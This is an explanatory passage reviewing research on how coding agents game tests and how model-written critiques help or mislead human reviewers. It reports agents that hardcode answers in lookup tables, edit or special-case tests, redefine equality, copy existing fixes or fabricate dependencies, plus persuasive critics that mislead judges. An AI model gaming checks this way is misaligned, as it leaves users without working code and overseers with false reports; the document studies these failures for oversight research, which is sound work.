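Coding agents can run tests while they work and revise the program until it passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large tasks, from writing a reader for a common data format to writing the core of an operating system. The agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests checked combinations of those features that the task description also required. The agents passed almost all of the visible tests, whichever model they used, but often did much worse on the hidden ones.

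One agent was supposed to build a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. Instead, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table over the real compiler because its visible score was higher.

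Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the tests of individual commands but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined commands. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between visible and hidden scores the "reward hacking gap", but an agent that honestly tries to do the whole task and fails will have the same gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which suggests that much of the difference comes from a lack of skill. Someone who sees only the visible tests can't detect either kind of failure.

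*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models deliberately pass tests with wrong code, by changing tests so that they contradicted the task. If the right answer was 2, a changed test might accept only 3. The main prompts told the model to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5 did so in 76% of tasks based on real software projects when a single expected value was wrong, but in only 2.9% of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote a special case for the tested input or redefined equality so that every comparison returned true.

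These models are from 2025, but some newer ones may be worse. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, compared models' scores on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro under standard and stricter conditions. The difference was largest for Cursor's own Composer 2.5, at 20.7 points. It was 14.1 points for Claude Opus 4.8 Max and less than one point for the older Opus 4.6. GPT models generally had smaller differences. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but that probably doesn't explain the result, since its own model had the largest difference.

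This can be consistent with SpecBench, where stronger models had smaller gaps. SpecBench mostly detects programs that don't fully work. Stronger models write fewer of those, but they could still be better at finding shortcuts.

Models don't always learn to game tests. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt to teach them to do so through reinforcement learning, with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. This was harder than expected with the Qwen 3 models, which did not seem to transfer exploits from one problem to another. The GPT-OSS models learned to use exploits much more readily when the researchers trained them on examples.

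### Do hidden or stronger tests help?

When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero. The setup partly guarantees this, since a model can hardly satisfy a wrong test that it cannot see. Hiding the tests also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests avoided this drop in performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

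SpecBench shows that hidden tests give a more accurate score, but this works only if the model can't predict them. The judges' tests in Wen and colleagues' study were also hidden, but wrong programs passed because the tests were predictable.

Hidden tests also miss shortcuts that lead to a working program. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on training a model, describes agents that were supposed to fix a bug and instead looked for the existing fix. One installed a published version of the software and read its code, and another read the history of the bug report. A copied fix can pass every test. This may be fine for a user who just wants the bug fixed, but a developer who rewards it is training the model to look up answers, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

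In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents had to set up software that needed a missing component. Some created a stand-in for it, and the tests passed only because of the stand-in. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common but did not eliminate it.

Strengthening the visible tests has mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points for the database task, grew by 25 points for the compiler, and barely changed for several other tasks. They suggest that better tests help when an agent has the skill but lacks the feedback, and can widen the gap when the task is too hard.

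*SWE-ABS* strengthens tests more systematically. A model writes plausible but wrong solutions that pass the current tests, and then writes new tests that catch them. This is a good way to find inputs like the numeric password. But it starts from a known correct solution, which a judge of a new program does not have.

Instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated in *ImpossibleBench*. On the short problems, with pairs of tests that contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The stricter prompt reduced cheating by OpenAI's o3 only to 33%. On the larger software tasks, giving models a way to hand the problem to a person lowered GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. This option also helps human judges,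 because a model that reports a faulty test gives them something specific to check.

Another approach is to look for gaming directly. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared hidden tests with a model that reads the code and a check for edited test files. According to Zhao and colleagues, the model detected gaming better than the hidden tests did. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 searched their training tasks for exploits in advance and found many that they had not seen during training and that their existing precautions did not cover. In *ImpossibleBench*, models that monitored the agents caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems, but only 42% to 65% on tasks with many files, where a person would need the help most.

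## How do model-written critiques help people find errors?

Models can critique prose as well as code. OpenAI ran two of the main experiments on whether such critiques help people, one on summaries in 2022 and one on code in 2024. Both used models much weaker than current ones, so their exact numbers are mostly of historical interest.

### Training a critic on summaries

Saunders and colleagues chose a task that people could still check, which was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They trained their model in three rounds to imitate people, without reinforcement learning.

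1. Paid labellers wrote questions about texts and answered them with short summaries. The model learned to write such summaries.
2. The model summarised more texts, and the labellers listed flaws in its summaries. The model learned to predict whether a summary has a flaw and to describe one.
3. The model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and the labellers marked the valid and helpful ones. The model learned to predict these marks.

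The training data eventually included about 6,000 summaries, 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgments of critiques. A single model learned to produce all three, so the critic was as capable as the writer whose work it reviewed.

Because the model had learned to rate critiques, it could also rank its own. If someone asks it whether a critique is helpful, it assigns probabilities to the answers "yes" and "no". The *helpfulness score* is

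P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

One summary was supposed to be about measures against the coronavirus but ended with a sentence about hate crimes. The model gave a score of 0.89 to the critique that the last sentence was irrelevant and 0.26 to a vague critique that something was inaccurate. A labeller accepted the first critique and rejected the second.

Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found those summaries harder to fault. (There were also signs that the models could detect flaws that they did not put into words.)

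### Eight suggestions per summary

In the main experiment, labellers had to list every flaw they could find in a summary, reading only as much of the original text as they needed. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by the model, with duplicates removed, sorted by helpfulness score. The researchers varied the randomness of the model's output to make the critiques differ. These labellers could copy a critique into their own list with one click and then edit it.

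There were three kinds of summary:

- summaries by the model
- honest summaries by a labeller
- summaries that the same labeller had written to mislead the reader

Each of the three kinds appeared with and without the model's critiques, making six conditions. A different labeller worked on each condition, and none of them had seen the text before.

The people who wrote the misleading summaries tried to include a severe flaw that a reader would need a long time to find. They might leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook, or contradict something the text implies without stating. They also wrote down what the flaw was.

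Labellers found about 50% more flaws with the model's critiques than without them. With critiques, they found flaws in 78% of the model's own summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the flaws they listed came from the model's critiques, and they edited only 15% of the critiques they copied. They spent about a minute longer for each additional flaw.

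### Why the researchers planted flaws

These results don't show that people's judgement improved, because labellers who agreed with whatever the model suggested would also have produced longer lists and lower ratings, even for summaries with no flaws.

The misleading summaries helped to settle this because their writers knew of at least one real flaw in each. The writers checked whether the labellers had found that flaw and judged whether the other critiques on the labellers' lists were valid.

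| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers who found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of listed critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first two rows both matter because a labeller who copied every suggestion would find the planted flaw whenever the model did, but would also copy the model's mistakes. The model's critiques were substantially less helpful than human ones on average, so copying them all should have noticeably lowered the share of valid critiques. That share barely fell, so the labellers must have rejected many of the bad suggestions.

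The labellers did not reject every invalid critique. Judging from the figures, the number per summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the list is used. If someone checks it again, the invalid critiques take up a little time, but if it determines the summary's rating, good summaries will lose points for flaws they don't have. Even with help, more than half of the labellers missed a flaw that someone had planted.

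Labellers also found more flaws when they were given more suggestions. In an earlier version of the experiment, they found an average of 0.74 flaws without help, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight. They did not take any longer with eight suggestions.

People who judge AI outputs do more than find flaws; in RLHF, they usually choose the better of two answers. Saunders and colleagues had tried that task before the flaw-finding one. They treated the majority verdict of five unaided people as correct and tested whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques written by people produced a significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been chance.

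The summaries may also have been too easy to judge. Labellers needed at most about ten minutes for each one, which left little room for help to make a difference. Saunders and colleagues therefore wanted the method tried on harder tasks, such as code.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT quotes passages of the code and comments on each in turn.

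In one example, a user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's location starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT flags this as insecure because another folder could have a similar name. A file in "/safedir-private" would pass the check. The same review also flags that the function opens files only for reading, which is hardly a flaw.

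To train a critic with RLHF, people have to rate its critiques, which is difficult when they don't know what is wrong with the code. They may be unable to check an obscure claim or notice that the critic missed something important. So McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. The contractors also ran an existing critic on the code three times and were told to use only bugs that it missed at least once. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

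The critic then wrote several critiques of the sabotaged code, and the contractor who had inserted the bug compared three of these critiques with their own description of the bug. The contractor rated whether each critique mentioned the bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained nitpicks or hallucinated problems, and also gave an overall rating. The researchers trained a reward model on the overall ratings and used it to train the critic, as in ordinary RLHF.

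Contractors agreed more often on which critique was better when they knew of a specific inserted bug. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse in automated tests. By a rough extrapolation, a version of ChatGPT without the critic training would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many of the inserted bugs.

### Completeness against false alarms

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also reports more problems that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure to adjust this balance without retraining the critic.

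The procedure forces the critic to begin by quoting a passage of the code, which means that it has to find something to comment on. It generates four versions of the critique and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic quote another passage in each of these and generates four continuations of each. After four rounds, there are 28 critiques of different lengths, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

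reward-model score + *λ* × number of quoted passages.

The number *λ* sets how much each quoted passage adds to a critique's total score. Suppose a short critique quotes two passages and has a reward-model score of 1.0, while a long one quotes five passages and has a reward-model score of 0.4. If *λ* is 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9. If *λ* is 0.3, the long one does, 1.9 to 1.6. In most of the experiments, the researchers used a middle setting that produced about four quoted passages.

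The researchers did not know which setting would be best for RLHF, because testing this would have meant collecting a separate set of ratings for each setting and training a model on each set, which was too expensive. The best setting probably depends on how careful the raters are. A hallucinated problem wastes some of a careful rater's time, but it can lead a careless rater to reject correct code.

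### Did CriticGPT help the contractors?

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years of Python experience. They could run the code and look things up, and they took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

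For naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. People had already caught all of these errors during ChatGPT's training, so they were easier for humans to catch than a random sample. For inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. Even ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did.

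McAleese and colleagues think the contractors found fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments. Some contractors also lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. The researchers were sure that better human reviewers existed. But the contractors were typical of the people actually rating ChatGPT's code, so the comparison suggests that those raters were missing many bugs.

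Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. These human-critic teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer hallucinated problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT, but more than unaided contractors. Contractors in the teams often deleted comments but less often added any, so their main contribution was to filter out false claims.

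It is unclear whether this made the critiques better overall. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person thought the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check, contractors reviewed "flawless" answers again without critiques and gave only 6% of them similarly low ratings.

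The 24% and 6% are not comparable, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as likely to notice a problem. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Suppose those were a quarter of all the answers and included every answer that a second person would have marked down anyway. Then people would downgrade 24% of them (6% divided by 25%) even if they never read the critiques. In that case CriticGPT would be useful for deciding which answers to recheck, but its explanations would add nothing. There were also no gold labels, so persuasive but false critiques may have caused some of the downgrades.

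One experiment did measure the accuracy of people's verdicts. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming contest problem had passed the tests. An early version of the critic wrote one critique of each solution, but this did not help the contractors significantly. The researchers suspect that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a working solution, while the critic had only one attempt to find the bug in the failing solution.

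McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI assumed that if contractors catch more bugs, a model trained on their ratings will write better code, but they did not test this. They noted that the assumption could be false, because a critic can remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If all raters rely on the same critic, they will tend to share its mistakes, and a reward model trained on their ratings will learn those mistakes.

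The code was also short, and the critic never had to work with several files. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs that arise from how distant parts of a program interact. It is hard to attach a comment about such a bug to a single quoted passage.

### Do people still search for themselves?

A critic adds to what people find only if they keep looking for errors themselves, and Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* that they often don't. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review the code. Most of the problems made the code harder to maintain, and the rest made it behave incorrectly. Some developers worked alone, and others started from a GPT-4 review, which on average identified 42% of the planted problems.

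Developers with GPT-4's review and developers without it both found a median of 50% of the planted problems. If those with the review had searched as well as those without it, and had missed problems independently of GPT-4, they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.5). The realistic figure is lower because some problems are easy for both people and models, but it should still be well above 50%. Apparently the review mostly replaced the developers' own search. Developers with the review tended to comment on the lines GPT-4 had flagged, whereas those without it looked at more varied parts of the code.

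Developers with GPT-4's review reported more problems in total, 11.8 per program compared with 7.7 without it, but the additional ones were mostly minor. The review did not save them time.

In a third condition, the developers received a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written it but presented it as the work of an AI. The developers kept nearly all of its comments but still took about as long as those who worked alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. This suggests that a better critic would improve the results without making reviews faster. The result doesn't show that developers can tell good comments from bad ones, because this review had no bad comments.

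Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers should see the model's review only after they have finished their own. This would preserve their independent search, though it would probably take longer. (In working software projects, according to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), developers act on many automated comments but also complain of faulty and irrelevant ones.)

### Critiques and the accuracy of verdicts

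In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) measured people's verdicts instead of the number of flaws they found. They had 32 people, most of them full-time data annotators, answer difficult multiple-choice questions from Chinese mathematics and English exams. The participants saw two answers by an AI model with the reasoning behind them, either alone or with two critiques by the model. The models were a small and a large version of Qwen2.5.

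| Exam and model | Correct with AI answers only | Correct with AI answers and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, small model | 53.1% | 56.3% |
| Mathematics, large model | 68.8% | 70.3% |
| English, small model | 59.4% | 67.2% |
| English, large model | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Critiques raised accuracy in three of the four cases and lowered it in the other. The percentages are consistent with 64 verdicts per cell, so the largest improvement would be five verdicts and the smallest one. Across all four cases, accuracy rose from about 62% to 64%, which could easily be due to chance.

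The researchers instead emphasise that people with critiques were usually more accurate than the model had been when it wrote those critiques, so they were adding something of their own. That is encouraging for oversight, but it doesn't show that the critiques helped, because people were also more accurate than the model when they saw only its answers.

In a separate experiment, people wrote the answers and critiques for each other. Accuracy rose on all five exams when people saw critiques as well as answers, for example from 82.5% to 90.6% in mathematics. But critiques take time to write, and that time could instead be spent collecting more verdicts without critiques and taking the majority. In mathematics, a majority vote with about the same total effort was right 86.6% of the time, four percentage points less than with critiques. On the other four exams, the advantage of critiques over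 voting was between zero and three points.

When a model writes the critiques, people don't have to, so even a small benefit may be worth having. Saunders and colleagues and McAleese and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing people who had critiques with people who had no AI help. Critiques should also be compared with letting people ask a current model anything they like, which is harder to improve on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges who received structured assistance did no better overall than people who simply consulted the model, which was already very accurate.

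### Scientists rate AI reviews of research papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own peer reviewers and from three AI models. Each model could read the supplementary files, run the authors' code and make up to five criticisms per paper.

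The scientists judged whether each point was correct. They rated the significance of the correct points from 0 to 2, then judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. The last column below shows how many points were correct, highly significant and well supported.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
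| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong about twice as often as the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best human reviewer, and the other two models did about as well as that reviewer. In 2022, by contrast, Saunders and colleagues' critic was clearly worse than ordinary labellers at criticising short summaries.

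The ratings are somewhat subjective. When two scientists rated the same point, they agreed on whether it was correct 86% of the time, but on its significance only 60%. The models' points also followed a fixed format with supporting quotations, so the scientists could probably tell which reviews came from an AI.

For someone who already has human reviews, a model helps mainly by raising new points. About 26% of the models' points did not appear in any human review of the same paper. Of these, 82% were correct, but they were less often highly significant than the points that humans had also made.

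Adding another model brings fewer new criticisms than adding another person. When Kim and colleagues paired points from two different models, 21% of the pairs made the same criticism of the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. All three models together raised 46% of the points that a human reviewer had made, so replacing the human reviewers with these models would lose more than half of the humans' criticisms.

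The scientists' comments give some idea of where the models are useful. One model compared a physics paper with its code and found that the paper described its central formula ambiguously. The scientist who rated this point was impressed and said that reading the code would normally take too much time. Scientists also praised the models for catching statistical errors and contradictions between sections.

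The most common complaint was that the models lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce the analysis. The details were missing, but physicists at CERN routinely keep them internal. An editor from another field might well take such a criticism seriously, because it is true and sounds important. Some false claims are easier to check. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a paper on air pollution had not corrected for a known bias, but the paper described the correction in several lines and an equation.

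The tradeoff between completeness and false alarms may be weaker for newer models than it was for CriticGPT. Kim and colleagues built an automated version of their test, in which an AI judge agrees with scientists about as often as scientists agree with each other. When GPT-5.4 could make up to five points per paper, 94% of its points met all three criteria, and it found 27% of the good points that human reviewers had made. With a limit of fifteen, it found 42%, and the share of its points that met the criteria did not fall.

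Nobody in this study used the critiques to judge a paper, so it shows that the critiques contain information an editor could use, but not that editors would make better decisions with them. Kim and colleagues also describe a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, where an AI model reviewed all 22,977 papers submitted to the main track. In surveys, authors and members of the programme committee said they found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews in some respects, such as technical accuracy. But in Balepur and colleagues' study, people's preferences poorly predicted what helped them, so the surveys can't establish that the AI reviews led to better verdicts.

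## When do critiques mislead the judge or miss the flaw?

A model reviewing the cat-and-dog query may find nothing wrong with matching students by first name, perhaps because it would have written the same query. It may rate the query as probably wrong but fail to explain why. It may also report a fault that isn't there, and if developers have rewarded it for convincing people, the report may be very convincing.

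### Flaws that the critic doesn't name

Saunders and colleagues tested whether their model detected more flaws than it put into words. The model wrote two answers to each question, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing between them:

- *G*, for generation: take either answer at random.
- *D*, for discrimination: take the answer that the model rates as less likely to have a flaw.
- *C*, for critique: have the model criticise both answers, have a person judge how serious each criticism is, and take the answer with the less serious one.

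Each letter stands for the average quality of the answers chosen that way. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, so *G* is 60%, and its two attempts at a question are independent. Both attempts are right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the model rates the right answer higher in 90% of these mixed pairs, *D* is 0.36 + 0.9 × 0.48, or about 79%. If a person using its critiques chooses the right answer in 75% of them, *C* is 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.48 = 72%.

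| Gap | In the example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *D* − *G* | 19 points | How well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones |
| *C* − *G* | 12 points | How well its critiques help a person to tell them apart |
| *D* − *C* | 7 points | What the model detects but its critiques don't convey |

For summaries, the gap *D* − *C* was positive and stayed about the same from the smallest model to the largest. On artificial tasks with known answers, it was positive for logic puzzles but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for reading comprehension. The gap can be negative because a person checks every critique, so the model loses little by offering one that is probably wrong. As models got larger, the gap seemed to shrink on most of the artificial tasks but grow on reading comprehension. Saunders and colleagues concluded that it isn't clear whether the gap can be closed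 in general.

A positive gap doesn't prove that the model could have named a flaw. The model might, for example, give a summary a low rating because its style resembles a careless labeller's. The ratings used as the standard for the summaries also came from people who missed many flaws.

Researchers do not seem to have repeated this comparison with current models. *DeepCritic* (2025) describes existing models' critiques as shallow and trains critics to examine each step of a solution more thoroughly, but it doesn't measure how many flaws critics detect but don't mention.

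The closest recent evidence is about code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) reviewed 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. All the patches passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong, and most of those 55 failed the stricter tests from SWE-ABS. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

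The researchers disclose that Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper. Two of the three also have ties to Trust My Bot, a tool that uses AI to review code changes. However, the team registered its plan for the Opus reviews in advance and published the verdict from every review.

The models accepted a wrong patch in 290 reviews. Of these reviews, 111 named the defect that made the patch wrong, 64 named part of it, and only 106 raised no concern at all. A person who saw only the word "pass" would therefore often miss a defect that the full review described. The models may have treated the missing behaviour as something the bug report didn't require, though the researchers did not test this. Claude models also classified the reviews, and no person checked the classifications.

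### Flaws that aren't there

A critic that has to name a flaw will name one even if the answer has none. Saunders and colleagues' critic worked this way, so they suggested using a separate score to decide whether to ask for a critique. Longer critiques also tend to contain more false claims, as CriticGPT's did.

The share of complaints that are false depends on how many answers are wrong. About 17% of the Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. For 1,000 such patches, the error rates of Shen and colleagues' reviewers at medium effort imply roughly the following results.

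| Reviewer | Wrong patches rejected (of 167) | Correct patches rejected (of 833) | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 88 | 48 | 65% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 67 | 71 | 48% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 61 | 167 | 27% |

These figures are rough because the study included only 35 correct patches. If 5% of patches were wrong, just a third of Opus's rejections would be right, even with Opus reviewing just as well. So when the model that writes the answers improves, a critic's complaints become less trustworthy unless the critic improves too.

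Of 27 rejections of correct patches in this study, 18 pointed to a real defect that the official fix also had, and only one described a defect that did not occur. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 demonstrated the problem, for example with an input and the output it produced. A judge can rerun a demonstration and then only has to decide whether the defect matters.

A judge usually can't check a complaint about an essay by running a test. The judge has to go back to the sources, and one who lacks the time or expertise may simply believe the critic. Saunders and colleagues warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. A language model's explanations also misled people in a fact-checking study cited in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026). People worked more efficiently with this help,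 but they also believed wrong answers when the explanation sounded convincing.

### Blind spots that models share

A critic can't report a flaw it doesn't recognise. In Shen and colleagues' study, more effort helped, but every model still accepted about half of the wrong patches.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
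|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

The models also tended to miss the same patches. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. They accepted 21 of the same wrong patches, compared with about 13 if their mistakes had been independent. A team using both would have caught 34 wrong patches, only five more than with Opus alone.

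Some of these shared misses may not be mistakes. A Claude model later judged that the bug report clearly required the behaviour that the stricter test checks for only six of the wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted one of the six and 17 of the 32. The table's acceptance rates therefore probably overstate how often the reviewers missed a defect that a user would care about, though six patches are too few for a better estimate.

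Shen and colleagues also found that remembering the official fix did not make Opus a better reviewer. They gave Opus only the bug reports and asked it to write the fixes. For 38 of 67 bug reports, it reproduced every changed line that the report did not already contain. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for bugs whose fix it had fully reproduced, compared with 31% of the wrong patches for other bugs. Opus may have compared each patch with the fix it remembered and accepted anything that looked similar. Another possible explanation is that the bugs with well-known fixes were harder to review.

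These three models come from one developer, but models from different developers make similar mistakes too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so the score counts only agreement beyond that:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

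The simplest version of *κ* counts two models as agreeing on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, *κ* is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The paper's version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident it is.

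They applied the score to 130 models and compared each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. As *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. In another experiment, nine models judged written answers from other models without an answer key, and each gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

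The bias towards similar models remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not test how well the models criticise each other's work. If the results carry over to critiques, a critic will tend to miss the mistakes that the model it criticises is most likely to make, and choosing a critic from another developer will help less as models improve.

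Mixing different models may still be worthwhile. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes panels of seven AI judges that read a debate and then discussed which side was right. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, their accuracy was 50.9% before the discussion and 48.1% after it. In panels that mixed five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The scores are low because the researchers had given some of the judges false beliefs about the topic. They had also given the judges in the mixed panels different personas, so the variety of models may not account for all of the improvement.

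### Critics that learn to persuade

A critic trained on people's approval learns to be accurate only as far as people can tell true critiques from false ones. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by imitation, which did little to reward persuasion. They said they did not know whether larger models would still write more helpful critiques if both the critic and the model writing the answers were trained with reinforcement learning. CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning, but part of its reward depended on catching bugs that had been inserted into the code and that raters knew about. The raters had no such reference for checking its other claims.

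*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model becomes more persuasive. A model with access to a science-fiction story advised a judge who had not read it. The model argued for one of two answers to a question about the story, and the researchers assigned it the wrong answer half the time. To make the model more persuasive, they generated several arguments and had another model select the one the judge was most likely to believe.

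The judge became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, because the selection helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. The judge in this part of the study was GPT-4 Turbo, so the effect on people could be different. But skilled human advisers can mislead human judges. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions about the same kind of story and recruited 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team. When a single participant advised the judge, 52% of the judge's errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

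Zhang and colleagues propose defending against persuasion by counting only the checks that a person carries out, however good the model's arguments sound. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but it breaks one in ten of its many requirements. Each time the organiser checks a requirement at random, they have a 10% chance of finding a conflict, regardless of the model's arguments. The faulty schedule would pass 22 such checks only about 10% of the time.

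However, if the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of the checks, a correct schedule will fail at least one of the 22 about 20% of the time. The method also requires a known chance that each check will expose a false claim. Unlike a schedule, an argument in an essay has no list of requirements to pick checks from. Zhang and colleagues prove their results mathematically and did not test the method on people.

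### Critiques of critiques

Another way to protect the judge is to have someone answer the critique. If a critic complains that the cat-and-dog query leaves out last names, a second model can point out that the request was only for first names, so the judge doesn't have to notice this alone.

In their 2025 paper on recursive self-critiquing, Wen and colleagues proposed that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They likened this to a manager who assesses a subordinate's report without redoing the work. So in some of their exam experiments, they added two more critiques, each comparing the first two. A person read everything and chose an answer.

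The extra layer seemed to help a little when people wrote all the layers. Accuracy rose from 60.9% to 67.2% on the English exam (four more correct answers out of 64) and from 90.6% to 93.8% in mathematics (two more out of 64). When a model wrote all the layers, the extra layer did not help overall.

| Exam and model | Answers and critiques | Answers, critiques and critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|
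| Mathematics, small model | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, large model | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, small model | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, large model | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The average was 64% both with and without the extra layer. One likely reason is that the models were poor at the task. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B one right and one wrong answer to questions it found hard. It reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when it wrote a critique, and 55.7% when it wrote a critique of critiques. When both original answers were wrong, it almost never found the right one. Current models are much stronger and might do better.

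The method also doesn't require the second critic to oppose the first, so the judge may read the same mistake twice. A debate assigns the two models opposite answers, so each has an incentive to find errors in the other's argument.

### What happened when people judged debates

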